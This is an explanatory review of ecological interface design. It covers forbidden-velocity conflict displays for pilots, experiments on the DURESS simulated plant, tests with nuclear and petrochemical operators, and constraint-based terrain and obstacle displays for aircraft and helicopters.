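The final step solves this problem by adding the intruder's velocity, v₂, to every velocity in the cone. Since v₁ = vᵣ + v₂, this gives the pilot's own velocities that lead to a conflict. On paper, the whole cone slides along the arrow v₂ without turning or changing shape. Its tip, which stood for zero relative velocity, now sits at the intruder's velocity. Van Paassen and colleagues call this shift the breakthrough in their design. They later learned that robotics researchers had made similar constructions, and that the Battenberg course indicator, a naval instrument for manoeuvring near other ships, had used the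 same principle since 1892.

### What the zone shows

For example, an aircraft might be flying north at 450 knots while an intruder 50 nautical miles to the north-east flies west at the same speed. The aircraft's velocity relative to the intruder is about 636 knots, directly towards it, so the two would meet in a little under five minutes.

If the pilot makes a change at once and holds it, the closest distance between the aircraft is d × sin θ, where θ is the angle between the new relative velocity and the line to the intruder.

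| What the pilot does | Closest distance (nautical miles) | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Yes |
| Slows to 400 knots | 2.9 | Yes |
| Turns right by 6 degrees | 2.6 | Yes |
| Slows to 400 knots and turns right by 6 degrees | 5.3 | No |
| Turns right by 12 degrees | 5.2 | No |

Slowing to 400 knots or turning 6 degrees is not enough on its own, but doing both is safe. An older type of display made this hard to see. It showed one band of forbidden headings, assuming constant speed, and another band of forbidden speeds, assuming constant heading. In this example, the forbidden headings run from about 11.5 degrees left to 11.5 degrees right, and the forbidden speeds from about 368 to 551 knots. The safe combination of 400 knots and 6 degrees falls inside both bands.

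In *Designing for Situation Awareness*, Mulder, Borst and van Paassen report that when a computer recommended such combinations to pilots who had the older display, the recommendation often appeared in the middle of the bands that the pilots were supposed to avoid. This confused the pilots and reduced their confidence in the system. Each band is a single slice through the forbidden zone. The full zone contains every slice, so a pilot who sees it can also see the gap that the two bands hide.

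### How designers draw it

On the cockpit display, an arrow starts at the symbol for the pilot's own aircraft. Its direction shows the heading and its length shows the speed. Two arcs mark the lowest and highest speeds the aircraft can fly, and a triangle marks the forbidden velocities. If the tip of the arrow is inside the triangle, the aircraft is in conflict. To resolve the conflict, the pilot moves the tip out of the triangle while keeping it between the arcs.

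Suppose the aircraft in the example can fly between 390 and 480 knots at its present height. The forbidden speeds on its present heading cover this whole range. The pilot can see at a glance that changing speed alone will not work and that the aircraft has to turn.

The drawing overlays three diagrams: a map, a plot of the aircraft's own velocity, and a plot of relative velocities for each intruder. Van Paassen and colleagues made the two velocity plots meet at the tip of the arrow because the pilot controls the tip. The map lies underneath, so the pilot can also see whether a turn leads towards or away from the destination.

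With several intruders, the display draws a zone for each, and the gaps between the zones are the safe choices. This matters because solving one conflict can create another. Mulder and colleagues cite an air traffic control analysis which found that controllers' responses to earlier alerts had caused close to half of all short-term conflict alerts. In the version for controllers, clicking on an aircraft shows its zones. The researchers first put this diagram in a separate part of the screen, but moved it onto the map because people sometimes lost track of which aircraft it belonged to.

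A version for climbing and descending replaces heading with rate of climb. The simple arcs become a curved outline, because an aircraft's best rate of climb depends on its speed. Heylen and colleagues showed this version to twelve airline pilots in films of 20 to 30 seconds. Eight found it hard to tell which forbidden zone belonged to which intruder, which may make even correct zones hard to use.

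### How the diagram differs from the envelope

An aircraft whose arrow ends in the forbidden zone is usually still inside its safety envelope, because the diagram plots possible actions, while the formal definition concerns states. The aircraft is on course for a loss of separation, but unlike the driver of the car 60 m from the wall, the pilot still has several minutes to change course. Widening zones with little free space left between the arcs show that an aircraft is approaching its safety boundary.

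Even with no free space left, the aircraft might escape by turning now and again later, or by climbing. The formal definition allows any action, including complicated sequences. Nobody can draw all of these on a flat screen, so designers assume that the pilot will make one change in the customary way. For turns, van Paassen and colleagues assume the usual bank of 25 to 30 degrees.

The first versions of their display assumed that an aircraft could turn instantly, so a pilot who chose a heading just outside the zone would still be in conflict after completing the turn. Later versions enlarged the zone to allow for the time spent turning. The correction matters for choices like those in the table, which clear the limit by only about a quarter of a mile.

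### Physical limits and rules

An aircraft that passes 4.6 miles from another breaks the five-mile rule but causes no harm. In the example, its relative velocity would lie about half a degree inside the edge of the cone. A relative velocity in the middle of the cone means a collision. A display that uses one colour for the whole zone does not distinguish between these two outcomes.

Designers can avoid this by distinguishing causal constraints from intentional ones. Causal constraints, such as the speed below which a wing stalls, come from physical law. People set intentional constraints, such as procedures and required safety margins. Vicente and Rasmussen already listed natural laws and organisational or legal policies as separate sources of constraint, but they did not work out how to distinguish them on a display.

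The forbidden zone depends on both the physics of relative motion and a rule that sets the radius at 5 miles. Nearly all of the zone's width comes from the rule. If the zone covered only passes within a tenth of a mile, its half-angle at 50 miles would be about 0.1 degrees instead of 5.7.

The other edges of the display also represent different kinds of limits. The lower speed limit is the stall speed, which is a physical limit. The upper limit in the vertical version is the never-exceed speed, which engineers set with some margin. The cockpit display also leaves out turns of more than 90 degrees because Mulder and colleagues considered them unproductive, although an aircraft can make such turns and a pilot may want to in an emergency.

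In an emergency, a pilot may have good reason to break a rule to respect a physical limit. For example, breaking a separation rule by passing 4 miles from another aircraft is better than stalling. The pilot can only make this choice quickly if the display shows which limits are rules and which are physical.

Another reason to draw them differently is how people treat rules in their daily work. Rasmussen observed that people almost never follow rules to the letter, even in nuclear power plants, and that their departures often make sense given their workload. An operator who has crossed many lines on a screen without harm may expect to cross the next one safely too, which could be fatal if that line marks a physical limit.

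Drawing the line for rules in a softer style may suggest to operators that they can use the margin. The margin allows for things the calculation leaves out, such as an intruder that turns unexpectedly. Rasmussen's diagram of drifting organisations shows both the boundary itself and, inside it, a second boundary that people perceive, with a margin for error between them. An operator who can see both lines can tell how much of the margin is left.

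For the two aircraft, a designer could give the zone a dark core for passes within half a mile and a lighter border for passes that would only break the five-mile rule. The core would be about 1 degree wide in an 11.5-degree cone when the aircraft are 50 miles apart, and nearly 6 degrees wide in a 60-degree cone when they are 10 miles apart.

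## Did the displays help in laboratory experiments with a simulated plant?

The displays generally helped. People diagnosed faults more accurately with the physical plus functional display for DURESS (the functional display) than with the physical display alone. They also lost less time when the plant began to respond at an unfamiliar speed. Some people benefited much more than others, and a few did well without the extra information.

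### Diagnosing a fault after thirty seconds

In the first experiment, which Vicente and Rasmussen describe in their 1992 paper, people watched DURESS on one of the two displays for 25 to 30 seconds without controlling it. Then they had to recall the final value of each variable and diagnose the state of the plant. Some participants were "theoretical experts", who knew the theory behind such a plant, and the others were novices.

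The researchers wanted participants to reason about something new, so they gave them little help beyond the displays. Participants had one session to get used to each display and no training in running the plant or finding faults. The researchers did not tell them which faults would appear, how often, or whether their answers were right. Participants entered remembered values on a screen that looked like neither display, which made it harder to copy a remembered picture.

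The plant ran normally in some trials and had a single fault in others. In a third group, which the researchers called random, the values did not obey physical laws. For example, a reservoir might fill while more water was leaving than entering.

Participants diagnosed the plant's state better with the functional display, but the experts benefited most. Participants who remembered the functional variables well, such as the flows and the balances of mass and energy, also diagnosed more accurately. Memory for the physical variables, such as valve settings, did not correlate significantly with diagnosis. Vicente and Rasmussen concluded that functional information matters for diagnosis. The correlation fits their conclusion, but correct diagnosis could also improve memory, since someone who has worked out that a pipe is blocked has a good reason to remember the flow in it.

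The functional display also improved memory for the functional variables when the plant was running normally or had a fault. The physical display did not show those variables, so people using it had to infer them, which may explain part of the difference. Another possible explanation is that bars and lines are easier to memorise than a plant diagram, whatever they represent.

The random trials test this second explanation. They used the same bars and lines in the same layout, but without the physical relations between the values. People remembered these trials significantly worse than the others, whereas they should have remembered both equally well if they had been memorising a picture. They were apparently using the relations to remember the values. Someone who remembers that inflow was greater than outflow can work out that the reservoir was filling, but in a random trial this inference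 may be wrong.

Vicente and Rasmussen claim only that the added levels of information explain the advantage "in part at least", and the evidence supports no more than that. To rule out the picture's form as a cause, they would have to show that the functional display lost its advantage on random trials. In their summary, they report only that memory was worse on those trials. The summary also omits the number of participants and their scores, so readers cannot tell how large the advantage was.

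### Six months of practice

The weak result for novices did not show whether practice would help them. Vicente and Rasmussen planned to test this by having novices control the plant for a long time with one of the two displays. Researchers used DURESS II, an interactive version of the simulated plant, for this work. It has eight valves instead of six because participants also control the outflow from each reservoir.

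Pawlak and Vicente compared the two displays on DURESS II in *Inducing effective operator control through ecological interface design* (1996), introducing faults while participants were running the plant. Hajdukiewicz and Vicente report in *Designing for Adaptation to Novelty and Change* that people handled the faults better with the functional display, and that several other experiments of this kind had results in the same direction.

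Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1994) described a much longer comparison, lasting six months, in *Ecological interface design and operator competencies*. Participants started the plant, tuned it, shut it down, and dealt with routine and non-routine faults. One group used a display based on ecological interface design and the other used a traditional diagram of pipes and instruments. At the end, each group ran the plant with the other's display.

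*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports that the ecological display helped participants detect faults faster, diagnose them more accurately and compensate for them faster. These are separate improvements, because an operator can notice a fault quickly but blame the wrong valve, or identify the right valve but take a long time to bring the plant back to its targets. Participants also differed substantially from one another, so the overall advantage does not mean that everyone with the ecological display did better than everyone without it.

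Researchers also ran two six-month process control studies to see whether using an ecological display would teach students how the plant works. Borst, Visser and colleagues write that the students gained both skill and knowledge, and call the findings encouraging, but note several limitations reported in the studies.

Torenvliet and colleagues (2000), in *Making the most of ecological interface design*, asked whether future operators would need particular cognitive characteristics to get the most from advanced displays. If so, a company might have to choose its operators to suit the display. Differences between people can also distort an experiment, because a few well-suited people in one group can make its display look better than it is. Hajdukiewicz and Vicente therefore gave their participants a test of learning style, the Spy Ring History test, and used the results to balance the groups.

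### A fairer test of adapting to change

Hajdukiewicz and Vicente thought that the earlier fault experiments, including Vicente's own, left open the important question of whether a display helps people adapt. People who perform better with a display during a fault may already have been performing better before the fault began.

Suppose people need 10 minutes for a task with one display and 12 with another, and a fault raises these times to 14 and 16 minutes. People are still faster with the first display, but the fault adds four minutes with either one, so neither display has helped them adapt. To test for adaptation, the researcher has to compare how much performance changes between familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

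Faults also affect participants unequally when each person runs the plant in their own way. A failed pump is a serious problem for someone who depends on it, but someone who has routed all the water through the other pump may never notice. Hajdukiewicz and Vicente solved this by changing how fast the plant's components responded, which everyone would encounter in the same way.

The participants were 16 engineering students, eight for each display, who had taken between one and three courses in fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. In each trial, the student had to start the plant, bring both temperatures and both outflows to their targets, and keep them there for five minutes. The time limit was 30 minutes. Each student completed 80 trials over about 25 hours, at roughly an hour a day.

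The plant behaved normally in nearly all of the first 60 trials. In the last 20, its speed varied unpredictably between trials, from ten times faster than normal to ten times slower. A heater normally completed about 63% of a change in 15 seconds (its time constant), but at the slowest setting this took 150 seconds. A student who expected the usual response would see little happen, turn the heater up further, and later find the water much too hot.

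The students with the functional display were faster even before the change. Both groups slowed down afterwards, but those with the functional display slowed down less.

| Average change once the plant's speed varied | Physical display | Functional display |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complete a trial | +43% | +24% |
| Time to first reach all four targets | +99% | +93% |
| Time spent settling after that | +112% | +58% |
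| Number of swings past the targets | −6% | −10% |
| Largest deviation from a target | +51% | −26% |

The difference in completion time, 43% against 24%, was statistically significant and came from the settling stage. Both groups took about twice as long as before to reach the targets, but the students with the physical display then spent much longer drifting out of range and correcting. The balance lines may explain this, since a person needs to know when the flows match before they can stop adjusting.

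The functional display was not better on every measure. In the normal trials, the students who used it overshot their targets by more than the other group did. When the speed varied, their largest deviations shrank while the other group's grew, and the two groups no longer differed significantly.

This tested one fairly mild kind of unfamiliar event. The components responded at a new speed, but none failed, no water leaked, and the balances on the screen remained correct. Two of the first 20 trials had also used altered speeds, so the event was not completely new. By the end of the last 20 trials, the students knew that the speed would vary, even if they could not predict by how much.

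### How the students controlled the plant

Hajdukiewicz and Vicente examined whether people ran DURESS II by following a fixed procedure or by adjusting the controls according to the plant's mass and energy. Someone who follows a fixed procedure sets the valves and heaters in much the same way each time, so the mass and energy take a different course whenever the plant responds differently. Someone who works from mass and energy varies the settings to keep both on a similar course each time.

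The researchers measured how much each student's component settings, and the plant's mass and energy, varied from trial to trial. Six of the eight students with the functional display were among the half of all students whose mass and energy varied less, compared with two of the eight with the physical display. For component settings, the numbers were reversed. The theory predicts this pattern, but with groups this small, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 13% of the time.

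The students' descriptions of their methods also support this. Hajdukiewicz and Vicente asked them to write instructions that would let a stranger run the plant exactly as they did. After the normal trials, everyone described one method. After the trials in which the plant's speed varied, all eight students with the functional display described adjusting their method to the plant's response, and four of them gave separate instructions for normal, slow and fast conditions. With the physical display, only three or four students described any adjustment (the paper gives both counts), and none wrote three sets of instructions.

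One student with the functional display wrote that, when the plant was slow, the operator should set every control to its extreme value to speed things up, then shut off the heaters once the temperatures reached their targets. When the energy line returned to vertical, the operator should turn the heaters up to match the heat flow shown on the display. The student used the line to decide when to act, so the method did not depend on knowing how slow the plant was.

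### Doing without the shapes

Two of the eight students with the physical display also coped well. They had found a rule for setting the heaters. The temperature holds steady when the heater supplies just enough power to warm the feed water to the temperature of the reservoir:

Q = cWᵢ(T − Tᵢ)

If the water level is steady too, the inflow Wᵢ equals the demand D. The feed water was at 10 °C, so the heater for the first reservoir had to raise it by 30 degrees and the heater for the second by 10. On the scale used in DURESS II, one unit of heating raised one unit of flow by 30 degrees. The final heater settings were therefore

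H₁ = D₁ and H₂ = D₂/3

When demand is 6 units from the first reservoir and 9 from the second, the final heater settings should be 6 and 3. One of the two students recommended turning the heaters down to these settings early, when the first reservoir reached about 33 °C and the second 15 °C, because any action would take time to show its effect.

The rule worked throughout the experiment because the changes in speed affected how long a heater took to respond but not its eventual output. If the feed water became colder or a heater delivered only half its set power, the same arithmetic would give the wrong setting, and the student would have to work out why.

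Hajdukiewicz and Vicente accept that people can make up for missing functional information in this way, but only when the reasoning is simple enough. In their study, most students who used the physical display did not find the rule in 25 hours of practice.

### What happened when the shapes became misleading

A second experiment tested whether people were using the shapes to control the plant. Sixteen new participants learned to run it over 60 normal trials, all with the functional display. By the end, 15 of them described using the shapes, for example by balancing the mass flows with a vertical line. They had evidently noticed what the line was for, unlike the people in Sanderson, Haskell and Flach's first experiment.

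For the last 20 trials, Hajdukiewicz and Vicente left the plant unchanged and altered the scales on the screen. Eight participants had unpredictable scales on individual components, such as valves, but correct scales on the mass and energy balances. The other eight had the reverse.

Giving the two bars of a balance different scales makes the line between them misleading. If the inflow bar runs from 0 to 20 and the outflow bar from 0 to 10, an inflow of 10 and an outflow of 5 each fill half their bar, so the line is vertical even though the reservoir is gaining 5 units.

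| Average change once the scales varied | Component scales altered | Balance scales altered |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complete a trial | +14% | +33% |
| Time to first reach all four targets | +27% | +41% |
| Time spent settling after that | +110% | +228% |
| Number of swings past the targets | +51% | +190% |

Altering the balances did more harm, although the changes on the screen were the same physical size in both groups. The differences in completion time, settling time and number of swings were all statistically significant. People had been relying on the lines, and their control became much less stable when the lines no longer meant what they had learned.

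The result also shows that people can use the shapes without being able to work out the same information themselves. The plant still obeyed the same equations, so a person who understood them could derive what the balances should have shown. Two of the eight participants did so and seemed unaffected. Five described relying on fixed ways of setting the components or on trial and error.

Participants seem to have used the lines as Vicente and Rasmussen intended while the lines were correct. When the lines were wrong, many participants were in a position like that of the operators at Three Mile Island, and a faulty flow meter could put an operator in the same position. The experiment had no group with the physical display, so we can't tell from it whether misleading shapes are worse than no shapes.

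### A small plant and a few students

The two experiments by Hajdukiewicz and Vicente took about 800 hours of practice, but they involved only 32 people. Eight people per group is enough to detect a large difference in completion time, but too few to establish how people controlled the plant or which kinds of people benefit most. Vicente, one of the design method's inventors, also worked on the first experiment, the six-month study and both of these later ones, so this evidence comes largely from him and his colleagues.

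DURESS II has 12 controls and four targets, and two students were able to reduce its heater settings to two lines of arithmetic. A similar shortcut would be much harder to find in a power station. That could make the functional display more valuable there, but the operator would also have many more shapes to check. Hajdukiewicz and Vicente called for experiments in other fields and in larger simulations like those used in industry.

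## Did the benefit hold for professional plant operators?

The benefit held only in part. In the main test, licensed nuclear operators did better with ecological displays while they were watching for faults that no procedure covered. They did no better once an alarm had sounded or when the plant's procedures covered the fault.

Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) describe a test with professional operators in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*. The few earlier experiments on power plants had used university students, who may work differently from licensed operators. One had tested the content of an ecological display without its shapes, and others had compared ecological displays with one another instead of with conventional ones.

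### A boiling water reactor in a simulator

The researchers worked at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, which has a detailed simulator of Forsmark 3, a working 1,200-megawatt plant in Sweden. In this type of plant, the reactor boils water and the steam drives a turbine. A condenser cooled by seawater then turns the steam back into water, which pumps return to the reactor. A reactor operator looks after the reactor, and a turbine operator looks after the rest. The researchers designed ecological displays only for the turbine operator's side, so their results concern turbine operators alone.

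These displays apply the same physics as DURESS to much larger equipment. The condenser display has separate areas for the mass flowing in and out, the energy flowing in and out, and the heat lost and gained. Steam gives up its heat to the seawater, so the heat lost should nearly match the heat gained.

Each crew used three sets of displays:

- The Traditional displays copied the plant's original wall panels onto computer screens.
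- The Advanced displays kept the plant diagrams, but process experts had added small trend graphs and some shapes that combine several values.
- The Ecological displays followed Vicente and Rasmussen's method.

The Advanced displays make this a harder test than the DURESS experiments, which compared the ecological display with a plain plant diagram. Because the Advanced displays also had helpful graphics, merely having such graphics could not explain any advantage of the Ecological displays.

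All three sets of displays had the same alarms, a similar layout and the same way of operating the controls. Operators with the Ecological displays could also open the Traditional ones for parts of the plant that the new displays left out, so the experiment tested a mixture of old and new. Lau and colleagues accept that this is not ideal for an experiment, but point out that industry usually introduces new displays in this way.

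### Before and after the first alarm

Six crews took part, each with one reactor operator and one turbine operator from the plant that the simulator copies. Each crew worked through six scenarios over two days. The operators could resolve the disturbances by following plant procedures in three scenarios but not in the other three, because the utilities had not anticipated the equipment failures and the work was unfamiliar.

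Every scenario began with five to ten minutes without an alarm. The researchers then froze the simulation while the operators filled in a questionnaire. The first alarm came within a minute of restarting, and the crew usually had another 30 to 40 minutes to deal with the problem. This design let the researchers score monitoring separately from intervention.

Before the experiment, process experts worked out the best response to each scenario and divided it into items worth up to three points. One expert watched the operators and scored them as they worked. The operators also rated how difficult the work had been because of factors such as missing information or too many tasks at once. Lau and colleagues used these ratings to adjust the scores statistically, so that differences in how busy the scenarios were would not obscure how well the displays supported problem solving.

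The table gives the main results. F compares the size of an effect with the random variation in the scores, and p is the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large.

| Question about the adjusted scores | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Did the display matter overall? | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Did its effect depend on whether procedures covered the event? | 1.97 | 0.19 |
| Did its effect depend on whether the alarm had sounded? | 8.09 | below 0.01 |
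| Did its effect depend on the combination of the two? | 6.08 | 0.02 |

Average scores across all conditions did not differ significantly among the three sets of displays. In the plotted averages, the Ecological displays stand out only before the alarm in scenarios that no procedure covered, where operators scored higher with them than with either the Traditional or the Advanced displays. The combined effect in the last row accounts for 12% of the variation in scores.

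A display passes Hajdukiewicz and Vicente's test of adaptation only if its advantage grows when events become unfamiliar. At Halden, the displays helped more with unanticipated events than with anticipated ones only in the minutes before the alarm. The difference was not significant over the whole scenario.

Lau and colleagues had expected a clear advantage throughout the unanticipated events, but it disappeared after the alarm. They suggest two reasons. Once operators have decided what to do, they spend much of their time carrying out the plan, which takes less reasoning, and the Ecological displays offered no new way of operating the controls. The shared alarms could also have contributed, because they gave every crew the same help in finding the problem.

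### Why better monitoring could matter by itself

Supervisory control is mostly watching a plant run normally. An alarm usually sounds when a value crosses a preset limit, and a fault can develop for some time first. Suppose a tank is holding its level when it springs a leak of 2 kg/s, and the low-level alarm is set 600 kg below normal. The mass balance is wrong as soon as the leak starts, but the alarm doesn't sound until five minutes later.

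Automation can delay the alarm further. If a controller opens the feed valve to replace the lost water, the level stays where it should be and the low-level alarm doesn't sound. The only sign of the leak is then that inflow exceeds outflow by 2 kg/s while the level holds steady. An operator who sees both flows can notice this and send someone to look for the leak before the feed water runs short.

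Lau and colleagues argue that noticing a problem early lets operators step in before it becomes a major disturbance. Their experiment doesn't show that this happened, because the crews scored about the same after the alarm whichever display they had. The scores also measured how closely operators followed the experts' solution, not how much power the plant lost or whether its equipment was damaged. The researchers recommend that later studies also measure the plant's performance, such as its efficiency.

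### Did the operators understand the plant better?

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Rasmussen judged it lacking in most of the nuclear accidents he studied.

The same team measured situation awareness in the same experiment. In *Supporting situation awareness through ecological interface design*, Burns, Jamieson and colleagues (2007) report that operators had better situation awareness with the ecological displays in "beyond-design basis" scenarios, which the plant was not designed to withstand and where operators could not rely on procedures. They found no advantage in scenarios within the design basis, where procedures were available. They concluded that ecological displays need support from task-based displays when operators are following procedures.

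Both analyses therefore showed a benefit only in scenarios that procedures didn't cover, which makes a quirk in the experts' scoring a less likely explanation. But this isn't a replication, because the same few crews supplied both sets of data. If the displays happened to suit those crews or the three unanticipated scenarios, both analyses would be affected.

Kwok (2007) gives a more cautious account in *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*, a thesis from the same project. Using three measures of situation awareness, Kwok found that operators new to the ecological displays had situation awareness comparable to that of operators using traditional displays. The two accounts are compatible if the gain in unanticipated events was too small to raise the overall level noticeably. Kwok expected operators to benefit more after further training and experience,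 but the experiment did not test this.

### Six crews and seven hours of training

The experiment had only six crews. Each crew used every display for one scenario with procedures and one without, so the main finding is based on six scores per display. One exceptional crew could change a display's average considerably. The small sample also weakens the conclusion that the displays made no difference elsewhere, since the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

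The short training probably put the ecological displays at a disadvantage. The crews had seven hours of training, six on the first day and one on the second, whereas the Traditional displays copied the panels of a plant where the operators already worked. Students in the DURESS experiments practised for 25 hours or more on a far simpler plant. It is encouraging that professionals gained anything from the new displays so quickly, although an unfamiliar screen may also have made them more attentive than they would be after a year of using it.

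The scoring may also have been biased, because the expert who awarded the points was watching the crews and could presumably see which displays they had. The experts had fixed the scoring items beforehand, which limits the effect of any bias, and Lau and colleagues cite earlier research in which different raters gave similar scores. But raters who agree can still share an expectation about which display is better.

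The adjustment for workload is also a problem. One of the five questions asked how far vague displays or missing information had made the work difficult, which is partly a question about the display itself. Operators reported less difficulty with both the Advanced and the Ecological displays than with the Traditional ones. If a display helps people partly by making their work easier, adjusting for difficulty removes some of that benefit. The adjusted scores therefore don't measure the full practical effect of changing the displays.

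### Adding tasks to the picture

Jamieson (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, also studied professional operators. They monitored a simulated industrial petrochemical process, diagnosed faults and responded to them. Some used displays then current in the industry, some used an ecological display based only on the work domain, and others used an ecological display that also included task information.

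These two kinds of information come from different analyses. A work domain analysis identifies the plant's constraints, as it did for DURESS. A task analysis describes what people have to do, in what order, and what they need to know at each step. For a condenser, the work domain analysis would give the designer the balance between heat lost and heat gained. The task analysis might give the steps for taking a cooling pump out of service, including the flow that the remaining pumps must reach before the operator stops that pump.

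In a companion paper, *Integrating Task- and Work Domain-Based Work Analyses in Ecological Interface Design*, Jamieson, Miller and colleagues (2007) explain how they combined several such analyses. They merged the lists of information that the analyses called for, then designed one display to provide all of it. Vicente was among the designers.

| Compared with the current displays | Work domain only | Work domain and tasks |
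|---|---|---|
| Time to complete a trial | Shorter | Shorter |
| Number of control actions | Fewer | Fewer |
| Fault diagnosis | No reported improvement | Better |
| Overall performance score | No reported improvement | Better |

The operators with the work domain display finished sooner and made fewer adjustments, which suggests they needed less trial and error. Only the operators who also had task information diagnosed faults better. This differs from the DURESS experiments, in which functional information alone improved diagnosis. Professionals may already know much of what the work domain display shows, or they may need help deciding what to check next. The combined display also contained more information overall, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

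Jamieson found benefits in how operators controlled the process, whereas Lau and colleagues found none after the alarm. Differences in how the studies measured performance may explain part of this contrast. At Halden, the experts combined speed with other items in a general score, so a gain in speed alone might not show in the score. The two studies also used different processes, displays and training.

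Both groups nevertheless came to favour combining ecological displays with support for tasks. Anokhin (2017) later reviewed the Halden results and also described ecological displays as most useful alongside traditional and task-based ones. This changes the original proposal somewhat, because professionals spend most of their time on work that has procedures, and they need a display that supports that work too.

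### Use in real control rooms

Industry had not widely adopted ecological interface design when Lau and colleagues wrote. They thought this was partly because there were too few realistic experiments to give nuclear companies confidence in the method. The petrochemical industry also continued to use other kinds of display. For *Evaluating control room interface design and automation in petrochemical operations* (2015), Schwartz, Ikuma and Harvey visited plants and interviewed operators. None of the systems they reviewed helped operators make decisions. The screens supplied data that operators had to put together themselves.

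Digital control rooms have since made it easier for designers to draw any display they want, but operators may still struggle to find the data they need. *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory* (2025), an interview study, found that managing the interface was a leading source of stress for nuclear operators. Important data often lay several screens deep, and operators lost concentration as they switched between screens. An ecological display could help by putting related values together, but it could also crowd the screen. The same study cites evidence that people decide more slowly and less accurately when a screen becomes too complex.

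Recent research on nuclear control rooms has concentrated on procedures. For *ATIM* (2026), a model that predicts how long operators take to act, participants in a simulated control room read written instructions, found the corresponding values on the screen and compared them. The researchers describe this as typical work in a digital control room. *Eye-Tracking Evidence for TACOM-Based Assessment of Procedural Task Complexity* (2026) used a full-scope simulator to study how complicated emergency procedures are, with 21 graduate students as participants. The researchers caution that these students do not represent licensed crews. Such studies can improve the handling of anticipated events, but they don't test how operators handle events that the procedures don't cover.

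Designers of other control rooms also start from tasks. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle accelerator, has an early rule that operators' workflows should determine each screen's layout and the order of its data. A designer following Vicente and Rasmussen would instead start with the accelerator's constraints and then work out the operators' tasks.

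Researchers still build ecological interfaces in laboratories. The prototype in *The Effect of Visual Attention Dispersion on Cognitive Response Time* (2025) has a main screen and four others for a simulated nuclear system. One corner of the main screen shows whether radiation is below its limits inside and outside the plant. Another compares the supply of cooling water with the demand and shows the difference. This closely follows the abstraction hierarchy, since the radiation display represents the system's purpose and the cooling-water display represents a balance that must hold.

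A company adding such a display to an existing control room would also have to fit it to the written procedures. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) uses records of real plant events to argue that mismatches in meaning between screens and procedures have become a central source of human error in digital control rooms, although the number of events is small because serious ones are rare. The finding suggests a practical risk for ecological displays, which introduce quantities that older procedures may never mention. If a procedure calls for action based on a water level while the new screen emphasizes a mass balance, the operator has to work out how the two are related, possibly during an emergency.

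## Does showing the boundary help pilots, or draw them towards it?

In flight simulators, pilots made better decisions in unanticipated events when the display showed how steeply their aircraft could climb. In some experiments they also flew closer to the ground. Later work suggests that the second effect depends partly on whether the display shows the required safety margin as well as the physical limit.

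### Climbing over a ridge

A synthetic vision display is a computer-drawn, three-dimensional picture of the ground ahead, which pilots can use in cloud or darkness. Pilots easily misjudge a mountain's distance or height in such a picture. Aircraft therefore also carry a warning system that commands a climb when a collision is near, but it doesn't show why the climb is needed.

*Ecological Synthetic Vision Display to Support Pilot Terrain Awareness* (Borst, Mulder and van Paassen, 2009) describes a display with overlays that relate the terrain to what the aircraft can do. In a later version, one symbol shows where the aircraft is heading, and a green bar marks the steepest climb it can sustain at full power. If the bar lies above a ridge, the aircraft can climb over it; otherwise, the pilot has to do something else, such as turn.

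The picture shows both the bar and the ridge as angles, so the pilot can compare them directly without working out the ridge's distance or height. Suppose a ridge 4 nautical miles ahead rises 2,000 feet above the aircraft. From the cockpit, its top is about 4.7 degrees above the horizontal. An aircraft that can climb at 6 degrees will clear it by about 550 feet, and one that can climb at only 4 degrees will hit it.

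Borst and colleagues compared these overlays with an interface that gave commands. Pilots using the overlays had better situation awareness and made better decisions in unanticipated events.

An earlier experiment tested the same approach after a total engine failure, when the aircraft can only glide and the pilot must find a landing place within reach. *An Ecological Approach to Support Pilot Terrain Awareness After Total Engine Failure* (Sjer, Borst and colleagues, 2007) reports that pilots understood the terrain much better with the ecological display than with existing terrain avoidance systems. Pilots improved most in understanding what the terrain meant for their goals. This should help a pilot choose a landing place, but it doesn't guarantee a safe landing.

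### A helicopter at thirty feet

A helicopter pilot flying among trees may have only a few seconds to decide, compared with the minute a pilot approaching a mountain may have. Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2021) tested twelve helicopter pilots in a simulator for *Design and evaluation of a constraint-based head-up display for helicopter obstacle avoidance*. The pilots followed a pipeline at 60 knots, 30 feet above the ground, and had to clear lines of 80-foot trees by at least 10 feet.

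They used three displays, all projected over the view outside:

- The baseline display showed height, speed and direction of flight, and drew a red outline 10 feet outside each obstacle.
- The advisory display added an arrow that filled up as the trees approached and showed the pilot when to climb.
- The constraint display added a line at the steepest angle the helicopter could effectively climb, and left the timing to the pilot.

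To calculate that angle, the researchers began with the power left over from level flight. They kept a fifth of the engine's 588 kW in reserve and subtracted the 202 kW that level flight needs, which leaves about 268 kW. Dividing this by the helicopter's weight gives a climb rate of 10.9 m/s. At a forward speed of 30.9 m/s, the steepest steady climb γₘ is therefore

tan γₘ = 10.9 / 30.9, so γₘ ≈ 19.5°

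The helicopter can't reach this angle at once. It travels 24.7 m during the pilot's assumed reaction time of 0.8 seconds, and loses another 60.8 m while its path bends upwards. Over a distance of 120 m, only 34.5 m remains for the steady climb, in which it gains about 12.2 m. The effective climb angle γₑ is therefore much shallower:

tan γₑ = 12.2 / 120, so γₑ ≈ 5.8°

This is the line on the constraint display, which is exact for an obstacle 120 m away and leaves a safety margin for anything farther away. With the experiment's trees, the line meets the top of the red outline at about 179 m, but on the same assumptions the pilot could wait until about 137 m. A pilot who took the meeting point as the last possible moment to act would still have more than a second to spare.

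In some flights, the researchers delayed the obstacle detection system so that it recognised trees at 50 m instead of 300 m. Until then, the red outline did not appear and the advisory arrow gave no help. The climb line worked as usual, because it used no obstacle data and relied on the pilot to see the trees.

The displays made no significant difference to how well pilots held their height and speed, to their average clearance, or to their ratings of workload and situation awareness. There was some sign of a benefit in the unexpected events, of which there were 48 for each combination of display and visibility. In good visibility, pilots passed too close in 8 events (17%) with the baseline display and 4 (8%) with the constraint display. In poor visibility, they passed too close in 19% of events with the baseline display, but the advisory display had the lowest rate, at 10%.

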